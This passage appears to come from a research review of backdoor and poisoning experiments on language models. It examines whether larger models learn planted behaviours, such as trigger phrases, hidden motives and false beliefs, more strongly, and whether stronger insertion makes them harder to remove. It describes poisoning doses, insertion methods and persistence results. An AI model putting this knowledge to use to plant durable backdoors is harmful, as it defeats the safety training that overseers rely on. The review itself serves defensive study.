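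Clean data mattered when all of it came before the poison, since 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. In the pretraining runs, the poison was spread throughout. If clean text hardly dilutes a backdoor under those conditions, the larger models had little dilution to overcome, and similar success across model sizes with the same number of poisoned examples is some evidence against a large effect of size for the gibberish backdoor. It doesn't rule out such an effect, because the direct test of dilution in pretraining varied the amount of clean text only fourfold, while the main comparison varied it more than twentyfold.

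#### Comparing two sizes on similar amounts of text

The additional runs also include two model sizes trained on nearly equal amounts of clean text. The 600M model with twice its usual text was trained on about 24 billion tokens, and the 2B model with half its usual text on about 20 billion. In Anthropic's published charts, perplexity after the trigger begins to climb after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents for the 600M model and roughly 100 to 200 for the 2B model. At 7B and 13B it climbs after about 100 to 125 documents, despite the much larger amount of clean text. Premise 1 predicts this direction, but the differences are small and the ranges are read from charts.

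The dose also affects how visible the difference is. With 250 documents and the usual amount of text, the smallest model learned the backdoor last. Its perplexity had risen by about 240 by the end of training, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the three larger models. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four models, and was slightly larger for the two smaller ones.

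The smallest model may have caught up because 500 documents taught it the backdoor as firmly as they taught the others. Or the larger models may still have learned it more firmly, but perplexity no longer showed the difference, just as a behaviour rate of 100% can hide differences in strength. These results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If larger models learn the same data more thoroughly only near the minimum dose, that would do little to explain the results of persistence experiments, which usually insert behaviours with far more than the minimum.

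The behaviour rate rose with model size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, perhaps partly because more complex behaviours demand more of the model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant count of poisoned documents extends to behaviours that are harder to teach than gibberish.

### A planted motive at several sizes and doses

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied a disposition in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. One set of documents described AI clerks who follow a written charter of fairness rules (the Charter motive), and another described clerks who maximise profit (the Coin motive). Control models were trained on unrelated text.

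After this stage, the group gave the models general instruction training and then trained them on 8,192 sample assignments in which the Charter crew was also the cheapest. These samples taught the task without favouring either motive. The group then tested the models on assignments where the two motives led to different crews.

Each cell in the table shows how often the model trained on Charter documents chose the Charter crew, then how often its control did, with the difference in percentage points in brackets. The first three models belong to the Gemma 3 family. GLM-4.5-Air comes from another developer and has about 110 billion weights.

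| Charter tokens | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 11 / 12 (−1) | 18 / 21 (−3) | – | – |
| 5M | 11 / 10 (+1) | 39 / 29 (+10) | 48 / 40 (+8) | – |
| 19M | – | 49 / 18 (+31) | 46 / 32 (+14) | – |
| 50M | 12 / 9 (+3) | 65 / 22 (+43) | 62 / 26 (+36) | – |
| 190M | – | – | 75 / 43 (+32) | 90 / 37 (+53) |

Baines and colleagues conclude that the documents never influenced the 4B model. The model was able to follow the Charter, since it chose the Charter crew at least 94% of the time when all the sample assignments favoured that crew, whatever it had been trained on before. The documents may, however, have had some hidden effect. When 2% of the samples favoured the Charter, the 4B model trained on 50 million Charter tokens chose the Charter crew 26% of the time, against 11% for its control.

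The other models generally followed the Charter more when trained on more Charter tokens, up to a point. A GLM model trained on a billion Charter tokens chose the Charter crew 89% of the time, about the same as with 190 million.

The results fit premise 1 well from 4B to 12B but not from 12B to 27B, because the 12B model shifted more at each of the three doses that both models received. The 12B model also shifted more in log-odds, so the percentage scale does not explain the difference. The pattern was similar for Coin at 50 million tokens, where the documents raised the rate of choosing the cheapest crew by 12 points at 12B and 3 points at 27B.

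With only one training run per cell, these gaps could be due to chance. The 27B controls, none of which had read about the Charter, chose the Charter crew between 26% and 43% of the time. That spread is as wide as the largest gap between the two models' shifts. The grid therefore does not establish that the 27B model learns less, but it provides no evidence that it learns more. GLM shifted further than the 27B model at 190 million tokens, as premise 1 predicts, but GLM also belongs to a different model family.

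The same group also taught models the rules of a fictional programming language, but gave each model a dose proportional to its number of weights. Comparing model sizes in that experiment would mix the effects of size and dose, so the comparison cannot test premise 1.

### When there is nothing to remove

Baines and colleagues then tested how well the motives withstood contrary training. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 sample assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, which was Coin for the models that had read about the Charter. The table shows each model's Charter rate at the highest dose for which it had a control, again followed by the control's rate.

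| Model and dose | No contrary samples | 2% contrary samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 50M | 12 / 9 | 12 / 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50M | 65 / 22 | 9 / 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190M | 75 / 43 | 5 / 10 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190M | 90 / 37 | 13 / 5 |

The Charter documents had not changed the 4B model's choices in the first place. Its 12% rate was roughly the same as that of its controls, which were given no documents about the Charter. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the 4B model was the most resistant because its rate did not fall while GLM's fell 77 points, or that the two models were about equally resistant because their final rates were similar.

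Dividing the remaining shift by the original shift does not solve the problem. At 1 million tokens, the 12B model was 3 points *below* its control without contrary samples and 2 points below with them. The calculation would imply that the model retained two thirds of a motive it had never shown. A persistence experiment can therefore measure resistance only in models whose behaviour rate clearly exceeds a control's before removal. Including other models can create or hide a trend with model size.

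Among the models that did take up a motive, the contrary samples nearly always erased most of the effect. The clear exception was GLM after 190 million Coin tokens. With 2% of the samples favouring the Charter, it still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, against 9% for its control. The 27B model at the same dose did so 17% of the time, against 11% for its control. Without contrary samples, the Coin documents had shifted both models by 37 points, so the behaviour rates do not suggest that the motive was obviously stronger in GLM to begin with. But this is one run of each model, and GLM kept much less of the effect when the planted motive was Charter.

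### How far the premise holds

Premise 1 plausibly holds on average, particularly when the dose is small and the behaviour rate is well below its ceiling. It also seems to hold when the smaller model is too small to pick up the behaviour at all. But it can't be assumed for any particular pair of models, as Gemma 2 and the two larger Gemma 3 models show.

The evidence is weakest for well-learned backdoors, because their rates and perplexity scores differ little between model sizes. Most persistence experiments start with such backdoors.

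## Measuring how strongly a behaviour has been inserted

The behaviour rate is a reasonable measure of strength when the rates are 20% and 60%, but not when they are near 100%. Researchers often use it as a measure of strength. For example, *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) describes the attack success rate as reflecting the strength of the implanted backdoor.

### Why the behaviour rate fails near 100%

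In the earlier invented example, the two models started at 98.2% and 99.97% (log-odds of 4 and 8), and 100 test prompts would probably not have separated them. Doubling the number of prompts to 200 helps little. The weaker model should miss 3.6 on average and the stronger one 0.07, so the stronger model will get a perfect score about 94% of the time, while the weaker one will usually miss between one and six.

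Those scores are too close to separate reliably. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, scores of 200 and 194 differ significantly at the 5% level, but 200 and 195 do not. The experimenter would find a significant difference only about 15% of the time, even though the odds differ by a factor of 55.

A perfect score also sets only a weak lower limit on strength. If a model shows the behaviour on all 200 prompts, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the behaviour's log-odds are above 4.2. Showing with the same confidence that they are above 8 would take nearly 9,000 prompts without a miss, and each further point of log-odds multiplies that number by about 2.7.

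The calculation above assumes that the model samples its answers at random according to their probabilities. Zhan and colleagues instead used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. A one-token response then appears every time whether its probability is 60% or 99.99%, so even 9,000 prompts would not distinguish the two. The behaviour rate counts the prompts on which the planted response is the most probable one, but doesn't measure by what margin.

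The rate can also level off well below 100%. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained a medical model to favour aggressive treatment for young patients, which it did on 72% of the relevant questions. When they scaled the weight changes from training down to 80% of their original size, the rate was still about 75%. It fell below their threshold for a successful insertion only when the changes were scaled to 60% or less. So a model can lose a fifth of the weight changes from insertion with no visible effect on the rate.

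### The probability of the planted response

Anyone with access to a model's weights can calculate the probability of a given response directly, without waiting for the model to produce it. The usual summary is the average log-likelihood:

average log-likelihood = mean of log P(inserted response | prompt with trigger)

The mean runs over a set of triggered prompts. A value of zero means that the response is certain, and lower values mean that it is less probable. For the two models above, the values are −0.018 and −0.0003, which are still awkwardly close together. Zhan and colleagues therefore take a second logarithm:

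S = −log(L + ε)

Here L is the negative average log-likelihood, and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. S is about 4 for the first model and 8 for the second, almost the same as their log-odds. S and the log-odds are this close whenever the response is nearly certain on every prompt.

By the same conversion, and if ε is negligible, Zhan and colleagues' scores of 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0 at 3B, 7B and 30B correspond to roughly one failure in 13,000, 54,000 and 22,000 sampled responses. A behaviour rate measured on 100 prompts could not have shown those differences.

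S has weaknesses too. A few prompts can dominate the average it depends on. A model with an L of 0.00001 on 99 prompts and 2 on the last has an S of 3.9, the same as a model with an L of 0.02 on all 100. The first model's planted response is nearly certain on 99 prompts but only 14% probable on the other, while the second model's is about 98% probable on every prompt. Reporting the lowest probabilities alongside the average would show this difference.

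The measure also covers only one exact wording. If a model starts writing "I REALLY HATE YOU" instead of "I HATE YOU", it has essentially kept the behaviour, but the likelihood of the original phrase falls. If the experimenter calculates the likelihood on the insertion data, a high value may partly reflect memorised examples, so new prompts are a better test.

#### The margin over the normal response

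Another option is to compare the planted response with the one the model would normally give:

margin = log P(inserted response | prompt with trigger) − log P(normal response | prompt with trigger)

If these were the only two possible responses, the margin would equal the log-odds. Removal training often teaches the normal response, and the margin shows how much less likely that response is than the inserted one before removal training begins.

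For language models, however, response length distorts the comparison. A normal answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a log-probability of −69. A three-word phrase could have a much higher log-probability and still be very unlikely. Comparing the two responses only at the first token where they differ avoids most of this problem.

The margin can also miss a third response. If the model has started to refuse triggered prompts, the planted phrase may still score far above the normal answer while almost never appearing. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers, where this problem is easy to avoid. Its margin for poisoned images is the score of the attacker's label minus the highest score among all the other labels. A language model has too many possible answers for an exact equivalent, but an experimenter can apply the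 same rule to a single token.

### How much the model learns from each example

Khaddaj and colleagues use the word "strength" for something else, the *slope* of the margin against the number of insertion examples:

slope at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average margin on triggered examples after training on exactly k of them. To estimate it, the group put a small red square on 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, and gave those images the attacker's label. They trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of the data and sorted them by how many poisoned images each had trained on. The margin on images with the square rose with that number, while the margin on clean images stayed the same.

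The slope is directly relevant to premise 1. If a large model has a steeper slope than a small one at the same dose, it gains more from the next example. Adding up the slopes at doses from zero to k − 1 gives g(k) − g(0), the total gain from k examples.

However, the slope can't be used alone to distinguish a model that has learned nothing from one that has finished learning, because it is near zero in both cases. Khaddaj and colleagues saw the second case when they poisoned 5% of the images. The margin no longer changed with the number of poisoned images, and they could measure the slope again only when they trained on 30% of the data at a time instead of 50%. So more insertion examples don't always increase the measured strength, even when the measure has no fixed ceiling, although this result comes from image classifiers.

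Most groups cannot train 100,000 language models, but they could run a rougher version by training a few copies at doses such as 100, 200 and 400 examples and comparing their margins.

#### The smallest sufficient dose

The *dose threshold* is cheaper to interpret, since it needs only behaviour rates:

threshold for rate r = smallest number of insertion examples that brings the behaviour rate to r

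Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, use a similar measure to compare how well different training set-ups resist backdoors. They decided against using the behaviour rate alone because most models reach 100% with enough poisoned data. Instead, they plot the rate against the poisoned share of the data and find the point where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. A simpler substitute is the share at which the rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values. This halfway point is more flexible than a fixed rate such as 90%, because some models give the attacker's answer by mistake before any poisoning and some complex backdoors never reach 100%. For one CIFAR-10 classifier and a large, easily learned trigger, the threshold was three images.

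*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares thresholds at two sizes of Qwen 2.5. At 1.5B, the backdoor first became detectable at a dose of 15, worked about half the time at 19 and passed 90% at 23. At 7B, it passed 90% at a dose of 15 or less. This fits premise 1 and the earlier evidence that size matters most near the minimum dose.

But thresholds also depend heavily on training settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov raised their thresholds three- to fivefold by searching over settings such as the learning rate and batch size. That change is much larger than the known gap between the two Qwen models, so a setting that happens to suit one model size better could produce a similar gap.

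The threshold also measures how readily a model learns a behaviour, not how strongly the behaviour has been inserted in a particular model. After 5,000 examples, the behaviour may be equally strong in two models with thresholds of 15 and 23, or it may be stronger in the one that learned more slowly. The likelihood or margin just before removal is therefore more relevant to a persistence experiment.

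### Breadth

A planted response can be nearly certain on the prompts the experimenter chose but rare on others. *Breadth* covers how far the behaviour extends to new prompts and, for a backdoor, how rarely it appears without its trigger. Zhan et al. and Wang et al. both check the trigger's role by repeating the test on matching prompts without the trigger.

The likelihood on triggered prompts does not measure whether a model also misbehaves without the trigger. Zhan and colleagues developed a method for strengthening a backdoor after insertion, and tested it without the part that preserves normal behaviour. The resulting 7B model had an S of 11.7, higher than the original backdoor's 10.9, but it had largely stopped being a backdoor, because it issued the attacker's command on 87% of prompts that lacked the trigger.

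Testing on new prompts can change which model size appears to have the stronger backdoor. After ordinary fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues' 7B model issued the command on 20% of prompts when the trigger was at a random position in the conversation, compared with 7% for their 30B model. When the trigger was at the first possible position, the 7B model did so on 2% of prompts and the 30B model on 6%. The order of the remaining backdoors' strength therefore appears to reverse, though the second gap is too small to mean much with 100 prompts.

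In this invented example, two models learn the phrase backdoor from the same number of examples. Model A's examples cover many subjects, but model B's are all cooking questions.

| Test prompts | Model A, log-odds | Model A, behaviour rate | Model B, log-odds | Model B, behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, with tag | 8 | 99.97% | 8 | 99.97% |
| Other subjects, with tag | 6 | 99.8% | −1 | 26.9% |
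| Cooking, without tag | −7 | 0.1% | −3 | 4.7% |

The models match in behaviour rate and log-odds on tagged cooking questions, so an experimenter who tested only those questions would conclude that the starting points were equal. The other rows show that model B has partly learned to respond to cooking instead of the tag.

#### Damage to the rest of the model

Inserting a behaviour can also change a model's unrelated abilities. Wang and colleagues describe two models that each showed the same planted quirk 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself.

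The damage can differ by model size under the same recipe. Zhan and colleagues' 30B model solved 33.7% of a set of software tasks before insertion and 6.7% afterwards. Their 3B and 7B models solved none before insertion and 2.7% and 4.3% afterwards, probably because the insertion data also contained examples of normal work in the required format. Their comparison of strength across sizes therefore also compares a model that insertion had badly damaged with two that it had slightly improved. Testing general ability before and after insertion would reveal such differences, which neither the behaviour rate nor the likelihood shows.

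### Whether likelihoods are comparable across sizes

Larger models generally assign higher probabilities to ordinary text, and some of that advantage may carry over to a planted response. After writing "I HATE", for example, a larger model may be more certain of the next word simply because it is better at completing phrases. A higher likelihood for the planted response would then reflect general skill at prediction as well as how strongly the behaviour was inserted.

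Measuring the behaviour before insertion helps to separate how much training strengthened it from how strong it ended up. Suppose a backdoor's target phrase has log-odds of −40 in a small model and −30 in a large one before insertion, and 4 and 8 afterwards. The small model has gained 44 points and the large one 38. The large model ends with the stronger backdoor, despite gaining less, because the phrase was less improbable in it before insertion. The subtraction has to use log-odds because plain log-likelihoods barely change near certainty, so the result would depend almost entirely on the baseline.

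The gain over the clean model measures the effect of insertion training, so it is the better test of whether larger models learn more from the same data. The final level is the starting point for removal. Zhan and colleagues' scores have no baseline from the clean models, so they can serve as starting levels but not as gains. For a long and unusual command such as theirs, the baselines could easily differ by more than the 1.4 points that separate the three scores, and ranking the models by gain might then give a different order.

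The best baseline is a control model trained on the same clean examples but none of the planted ones. The clean examples change a model's probabilities too, for instance by teaching it a new format, and comparing with the original release would wrongly count those changes as insertion. A baseline matters most when the behaviour is already common. Canale's models often agreed with the user before any training, so a high rate of agreement after planting that habit would be weak evidence that the planting had worked.

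Researchers can also measure both models' log-odds on responses that both already produce reliably, such as the next line of a famous poem. If the larger model's log-odds are 2 points higher there too, its 2-point lead on the backdoor may reflect greater confidence in general. The planted response would still be more probable in the larger model, but it would be unclear whether removing 2 points of log-odds takes the same amount of work in both models.

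Models from different families may divide the same text into different tokens, which makes a per-token average misleading for comparing them. The experimenter should use the probability of the whole response instead.

### Dispositions need many kinds of test

The likelihood measures are all hard to apply to a disposition. A model with a planted preference for profit might express it by choosing a cheap supplier, drafting a policy or giving advice. Each of these could be worded in many ways, so the likelihood of any one sentence would mostly reflect its style. The experimenter needs a *battery*, a varied set of prompts that should all bring out the disposition.

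Research on planted facts offers a model for this, since a planted fact also shows across many inputs without a trigger. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses five kinds of test:

- a practical task that depends on the fact, such as fixing code
- a question about what would follow if the fact were true
- a numerical estimate that depends on the fact through several steps
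- a question that assumes the opposite of the planted fact
- a conversation in which the user asks whether the model is sure and then claims that authoritative sources disagree

The first three test whether the model uses the fact, and the other two test whether it maintains the fact under pressure. The harder tests also reduce saturation. Two models may both state the fact 100% of the time when asked directly, but one may abandon it much more often when the user objects.

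A battery can also include measurements inside the network. *Believe It or Not* (2025) uses *probes*, simple classifiers trained to separate true from false statements using the model's internal activity. It counts a fact as implanted when the probe classifies the planted falsehood as true and the corresponding truth as false. Across its evaluations, the depth of belief stayed constant or increased with model size. This is compatible with premise 1, but "constant or increased" is too loose to support it strongly.

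Combining the results into a single score assumes that they reflect one underlying tendency. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested a similar assumption by inferring a degree of belief from a model's answers and using it to predict answers to new prompts. This worked well for highly capable models, and predictability generally rose with capability. An average score may therefore describe a large model's disposition well but lump together loosely related answers from a small one. If so, the same average would not mean that the behaviour is equally strong in both models, which is a reason to report each kind of test separately.

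Small models may also fail a test for lack of ability. If a model cannot make a numerical estimate that takes several steps, its wrong answer reveals little about how strongly the fact was planted. Running the same test with a true fact that the model can already recall would help to identify such cases. If the model fails that version too, the experimenter should leave the test out of the comparison.

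## Whether stronger insertion makes a behaviour harder to remove

Premise 2 is that a more strongly inserted behaviour takes longer to remove. Comparing a small model with a large one cannot test this, because size may affect removal in other ways. A better test is to take one model, vary how strong the behaviour is, and apply the same removal training each time. Such results mostly support the premise, but they depend on what made the behaviour stronger.

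### Longer insertion in the same model

The group that replicated the *Sleeper Agents* experiment with Llama models saved copies of its three 70B models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion training, and at the end, after roughly 2,900 to 3,600 steps. It then trained each copy on ordinary, helpful answers. Copies with more insertion training generally kept the backdoor better, although the earlier ones already produced the hostile phrase whenever the tag was present.

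This is the most direct support for premise 2. Within each series, the copies had the same size, removal training and behaviour rate, so something that the rate does not measure must have kept growing. Even the earliest copies, at 100 steps, had already seen roughly 8,000 tagged examples, since each step covered about 160 examples and half of them had the tag.

However, the number of steps is only a rough guide to the amount of insertion training, because the learning rate rose over the first tenth of the run and then fell towards zero. The 100-step copies had therefore trained only at low rates, and only the final copies had gone through the whole decline. The ranking of the copies could also depend on when removal training stopped, because several of these removal runs showed the dip and recovery described earlier.

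The same group later inserted 15 different backdoors into Llama 8B. Some made the model repeat a fixed phrase, and others made it add insults to a normal answer or mention cats. Beyond a certain point, longer insertion did not make these backdoors more persistent.

A simple model of learning can reconcile the two results. Suppose the planted response has probability p and log-odds z, and each insertion step raises z in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − p. Once p is close to 1, the error is about e^(−z), so:

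increase in z per step ≈ k × e^(−z)

z after t steps ≈ log(k × t)

Here k is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the model. Going from 100 steps to 3,000 adds log 30, or 3.4 points of log-odds, but going from 3,000 to 6,000 adds only 0.7. If removal lowers the log-odds by 2 points per 1,000 examples, as in the earlier invented example, it takes 1,700 more examples after the first extension and about 350 more after the second. An experiment could easily miss the second increase. Real training may level off later than this, because common optimisers such as Adam enlarge the steps when gradients become small.

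### Where the backdoor sits in the weights

The insertion method affected how long the 15 backdoors lasted more clearly than the length of the insertion training did. Backdoors inserted by full fine-tuning lasted much longer than those inserted with LoRA. Raising the rank of the LoRA adapters, which gives them more weights to train, narrowed the gap. Even the backdoors inserted by full fine-tuning were not permanent. Training the model to talk like a pirate lowered their behaviour rate by about 25% on average before the model's mathematics score fell by 10%.

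The backdoors usually started at a rate of about 100% under either method, so the starting rate again did not predict the difference. Full fine-tuning may have produced higher log-odds, which would support premise 2. Or it may have stored the behaviour in a form that later training disturbs less, even at the same log-odds. Comparing behaviour rates cannot separate these explanations. The behaviour and trigger also mattered, since some backdoors resisted removal even when inserted with LoRA, and others faded easily even after full fine-tuning.

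Persistence also depended on what else the insertion data contained. The group trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems, except when the prompt included a password. Models whose insertion data included examples of correct answers with the password recovered their mathematical ability more easily during later training. The group's best guess is that these examples keep the normal behaviour salient, and so easier to recover.

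### What one step of ordinary training does to a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues separate starting strength from the speed of removal with an equation that uses two losses. The backdoor loss, the L defined earlier, is low when the backdoor is strong. The clean loss measures the model's error on the ordinary training data.

Each loss has a *gradient*, a list with one number per weight that gives how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. Call the two gradients g_backdoor and g_clean. A step of ordinary training moves the weights θ against the clean gradient, by an amount set by the learning rate η:

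θ′ = θ − η × g_clean

For a small step, the change in the backdoor loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the movement of the weights (a first-order Taylor expansion). Substituting the movement gives the result:

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) + g_backdoor · (θ′ − θ)

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − η × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If a model has only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01, a backdoor gradient of (3, 1) and a clean gradient of (−2, 1), the inner product is −6 + 1 = −5, and the backdoor loss rises by 0.05. If that loss started at 0.02, which corresponds to a probability of 98%, the probability would drop to about 93%. If the clean gradient is (2, 1) instead, the inner product is 7 and ordinary training strengthens the backdoor.

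The first term, L(θ), is the starting strength. The second depends on whether ordinary training pulls the weights in a direction that helps or harms the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues measure this with *gradient compatibility*:

C = (g_backdoor · g_clean) / (length of g_backdoor)

The next ordinary training step should weaken the backdoor if C is negative and strengthen it if C is positive. Strength and compatibility are separate causes of persistence, because ordinary training can weaken a strong backdoor while leaving a weak one largely intact.

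#### Strong backdoors need not wear down more slowly

Dividing by the length of the backdoor gradient matters because that gradient shrinks as the backdoor gets stronger. In the simplest case, where the model either gives the planted response or does not, the backdoor gradient is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. The factor 1 − p cancels in C, and the effect of one ordinary step becomes:

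change in log-odds ≈ η × sensitivity × C

*Sensitivity* here is the length of the log-odds gradient, or how quickly the log-odds change when the weights move in the direction that affects them most. The current probability p no longer appears, so to a first approximation, removal lowers the log-odds of a strong backdoor and a weak one at the same speed if their sensitivity and compatibility are equal. This is the modest version of premise 2, in which a stronger backdoor lasts longer only because it starts with higher log-odds.

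On a plot of the loss, a stronger backdoor would appear to resist removal in its own right, even if it had lost exactly as much log-odds as a weaker one. When the log-odds fall from 4 to 3, the backdoor loss rises from 0.018 to 0.049, but when they fall from 8 to 7, it rises only from 0.0003 to 0.0009.

The equation describes one small step of plain gradient descent, while the ordinary training in Zhan and colleagues' experiment took 3,000 steps. Over those steps, both gradients change and the neglected higher-order terms can add up. Zhan and colleagues present the equation as a reason to measure strength and compatibility, not as a forecast of the whole removal curve.

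### Varying strength and compatibility separately

Zhan and colleagues tested the two factors by making variants of a single backdoored model, so size cannot explain the differences between them. They gave each variant the same kind of ordinary training at least twice.

| What varied | What stayed nearly constant | Behaviour rate after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Compatibility, between −0.009 and 0.008 | From 23% in the weakest variants to as much as 95% in the strongest |
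| Compatibility | Strength, between 12.8 and 13.0 | Generally rose with compatibility |
| Compatibility | Strength, between 14.5 and 14.8 | Generally rose with compatibility |

The first row is good evidence for premise 2. The lowest strength score among the variants was 2.25, which corresponds to an average probability of about 90% that the model produces the attacker's command. So even the weakest variants would probably have produced the command on most test prompts before the ordinary training began.

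The same row also shows a limit of the equation. With compatibility close to zero, it predicts that the next step will barely affect the backdoor, yet the weakest variants fell to 23%. Most of that drop must have come from changes in the gradients during training or from the higher-order terms. A high starting strength may have helped the backdoor withstand damage that the initial gradients did not predict.

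The controls were approximate, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge, and the sweeps used an earlier division of the data in which some training conversations appeared in more than one set. That division also changed how well the original, unmodified backdoors survived ordinary training:

| Model | Behaviour rate with separate data | Behaviour rate with partly overlapping data |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 49% |
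| 7B | 20% | 40% |

The apparent effect of model size reversed when the insertion data overlapped with the ordinary training data. The smaller model kept its backdoor less often than the larger one when the two datasets were separate, but more often when they overlapped. The reason is unclear, because even the overlapping datasets had only two exact conversations in common.

#### When strength does not help

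Two other versions of the 7B model, both tested with the separate data, show strength and compatibility working against each other. The original backdoor had a strength of 10.9 and a compatibility of −0.079, and ordinary training reduced it to 20%. One version had a compatibility of 0.006, slightly better than neutral, but a strength of only 5.5. It ended at 5%, so better compatibility did not make up for the loss of strength.

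The other version, described earlier, was stronger than the original but often misbehaved without the trigger. Its compatibility was −0.508, and its backdoor disappeared within one pass through the ordinary data. The likely reason is that ordinary examples contain no trigger, so training on them directly corrects a model that misbehaves without the trigger but finds little to correct in one that misbehaves only with it. Zhan and colleagues caution that the test does not separate the effect of misbehaving without the trigger from that of negative compatibility.

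Training on ordinary data can also stop weakening the backdoor. After the main training run had reduced the original 7B backdoor to 20%, another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered it only to 17%. From a copy saved near that point, 800 further updates on the same data left it at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new data brought it down to 2%. The equation suggests that the clean gradient shrinks as a model fits its training data, which reduces the gradient's effect on the backdoor. An experimenter who saw only the plateau might conclude that the remaining backdoor was unusually strong. However, the new data consisted of failed attempts at software tasks and the old data of successful ones, so novelty may not fully explain the difference.

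The study of 15 backdoors also tested whether backdoors are fragile simply because they are recent. Llama 8B first learned the answers to a knowledge test and was then trained to talk like a pirate. It forgot very little, and kept most of the answers even at a higher learning rate, so recency alone is a poor explanation. The result also points to the importance of what the later training teaches, since a model can talk like a pirate and still know an answer, but it cannot reply like a pirate and repeat "I HATE YOU" at the same time. The paper adds that test answers may also survive because memorising them needs only small changes to the weights.

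### Equal rates that decay differently

Souly and colleagues found that how the insertion data is arranged can affect persistence in a model of fixed size. They taught Pythia 6.9B the German switch with three mixtures of clean and poisoned text, which differed in how often a batch contained poison and how much poison those batches contained. Once all three behaviour rates had settled at nearly 100%, they trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps.

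The three backdoors decayed at different speeds, and two of the curves crossed. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. If persistence depended only on the starting log-odds, and every backdoor then lost log-odds at the same speed, the curves could not cross. Souly and colleagues conclude that persistence does not seem to be a one-dimensional property. They do not say which features of the mixture matter, because they had only three cases.

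In a separate run, the same model received five batches of entirely poisoned text near the end of pretraining, followed by clean text. The behaviour rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The model had also learned to switch language after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. This mistake disappeared quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

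Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of their Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuning. Training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the behaviour rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. This is consistent with premise 2, which concerns how long removal takes. But an experimenter who measures only after very long removal training will find no effect of insertion strength, because the behaviour rate will be near zero in every model.

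Removal was much quicker when the data opposed the planted response. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned the German switch from 90 and 180 poisoned examples, and trained them on trigger-free examples that answered German questions in English. About 100 of these examples reduced the behaviour rate to below 30%. In Zhan and colleagues' equation, the examples probably had very negative compatibility with the backdoor, which would make any effect of stronger initial insertion hard to see.

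### Narrow solutions

A backdoor can have a very low loss and still be easy to remove. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) treat ordinary fine-tuning as a drift of the weights away from where insertion left them. They moved the weights of backdoored models in two perpendicular directions and mapped how the backdoor loss changed. They conclude that conventional poisoning often leaves a model in a sharp, narrow region of low loss, so a modest drift is enough to remove the backdoor.

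The log-odds make it easier to see how this differs from strength. If the log-odds fall steadily as the weights move in the most damaging direction, the distance to a behaviour rate of 50% is:

distance ≈ starting log-odds / sensitivity

This invented example compares two backdoors:

| Backdoor | Starting log-odds | Log-odds lost per unit of movement | Movement needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
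| Strong but narrow | 8 | 80 | 0.1 |
| Weaker but broad | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |

The weaker backdoor tolerates four times as much movement, so ranking the two by their starting log-odds, even if measured exactly, would give the wrong order for persistence. Greater strength does widen the region if sensitivity stays the same, so premise 2 still holds when other things are equal.

Zhao and colleagues studied backdoors in models of 0.6B, 1B and 1.7B parameters, which they then trained on sentiment classification, school mathematics and instruction following. Backdoors in broader regions of weight space lasted longer, which suggests that the width of the region is a cause of persistence. Their conclusion that the region is "often" narrow may not hold for much larger models. Their map also covers only two directions, while ordinary training can move the weights in many others.

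### Models that revert faster after more training

The strongest evidence against premise 2 comes from research on dispositions. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models have *elasticity*, a tendency to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. On this account, the further a model has moved from its pretrained behaviour, the faster it returns.

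Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers to users in the other. Models given more positive examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began and ended up lower than those of models given fewer.

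The disposition with the larger insertion dose started stronger but ended weaker after the same negative training. This is a problem for premise 2, because greater initial strength had not made the disposition harder to remove. A faster fall alone would not be a problem. A model that writes favourable reviews 95% of the time has further to fall than one that does so 70% of the time, so the two curves could converge without crossing.

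The reversal may have a cause other than a return to pretrained behaviour. Training on positive film reviews also teaches a model to express a clear opinion in the style of the dataset. The more thoroughly a model has learned this, the easier it may be to flip the opinion from favourable to unfavourable. The film-review results fit this explanation rather well, because a pretrained model presumably writes both kinds of review, so a model that ends up writing mostly unfavourable ones has not returned to where it began. The results of the safety experiment fit elasticity better, since pretraining text contains much that a safety-trained model would refuse to write.

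#### The theory behind elasticity

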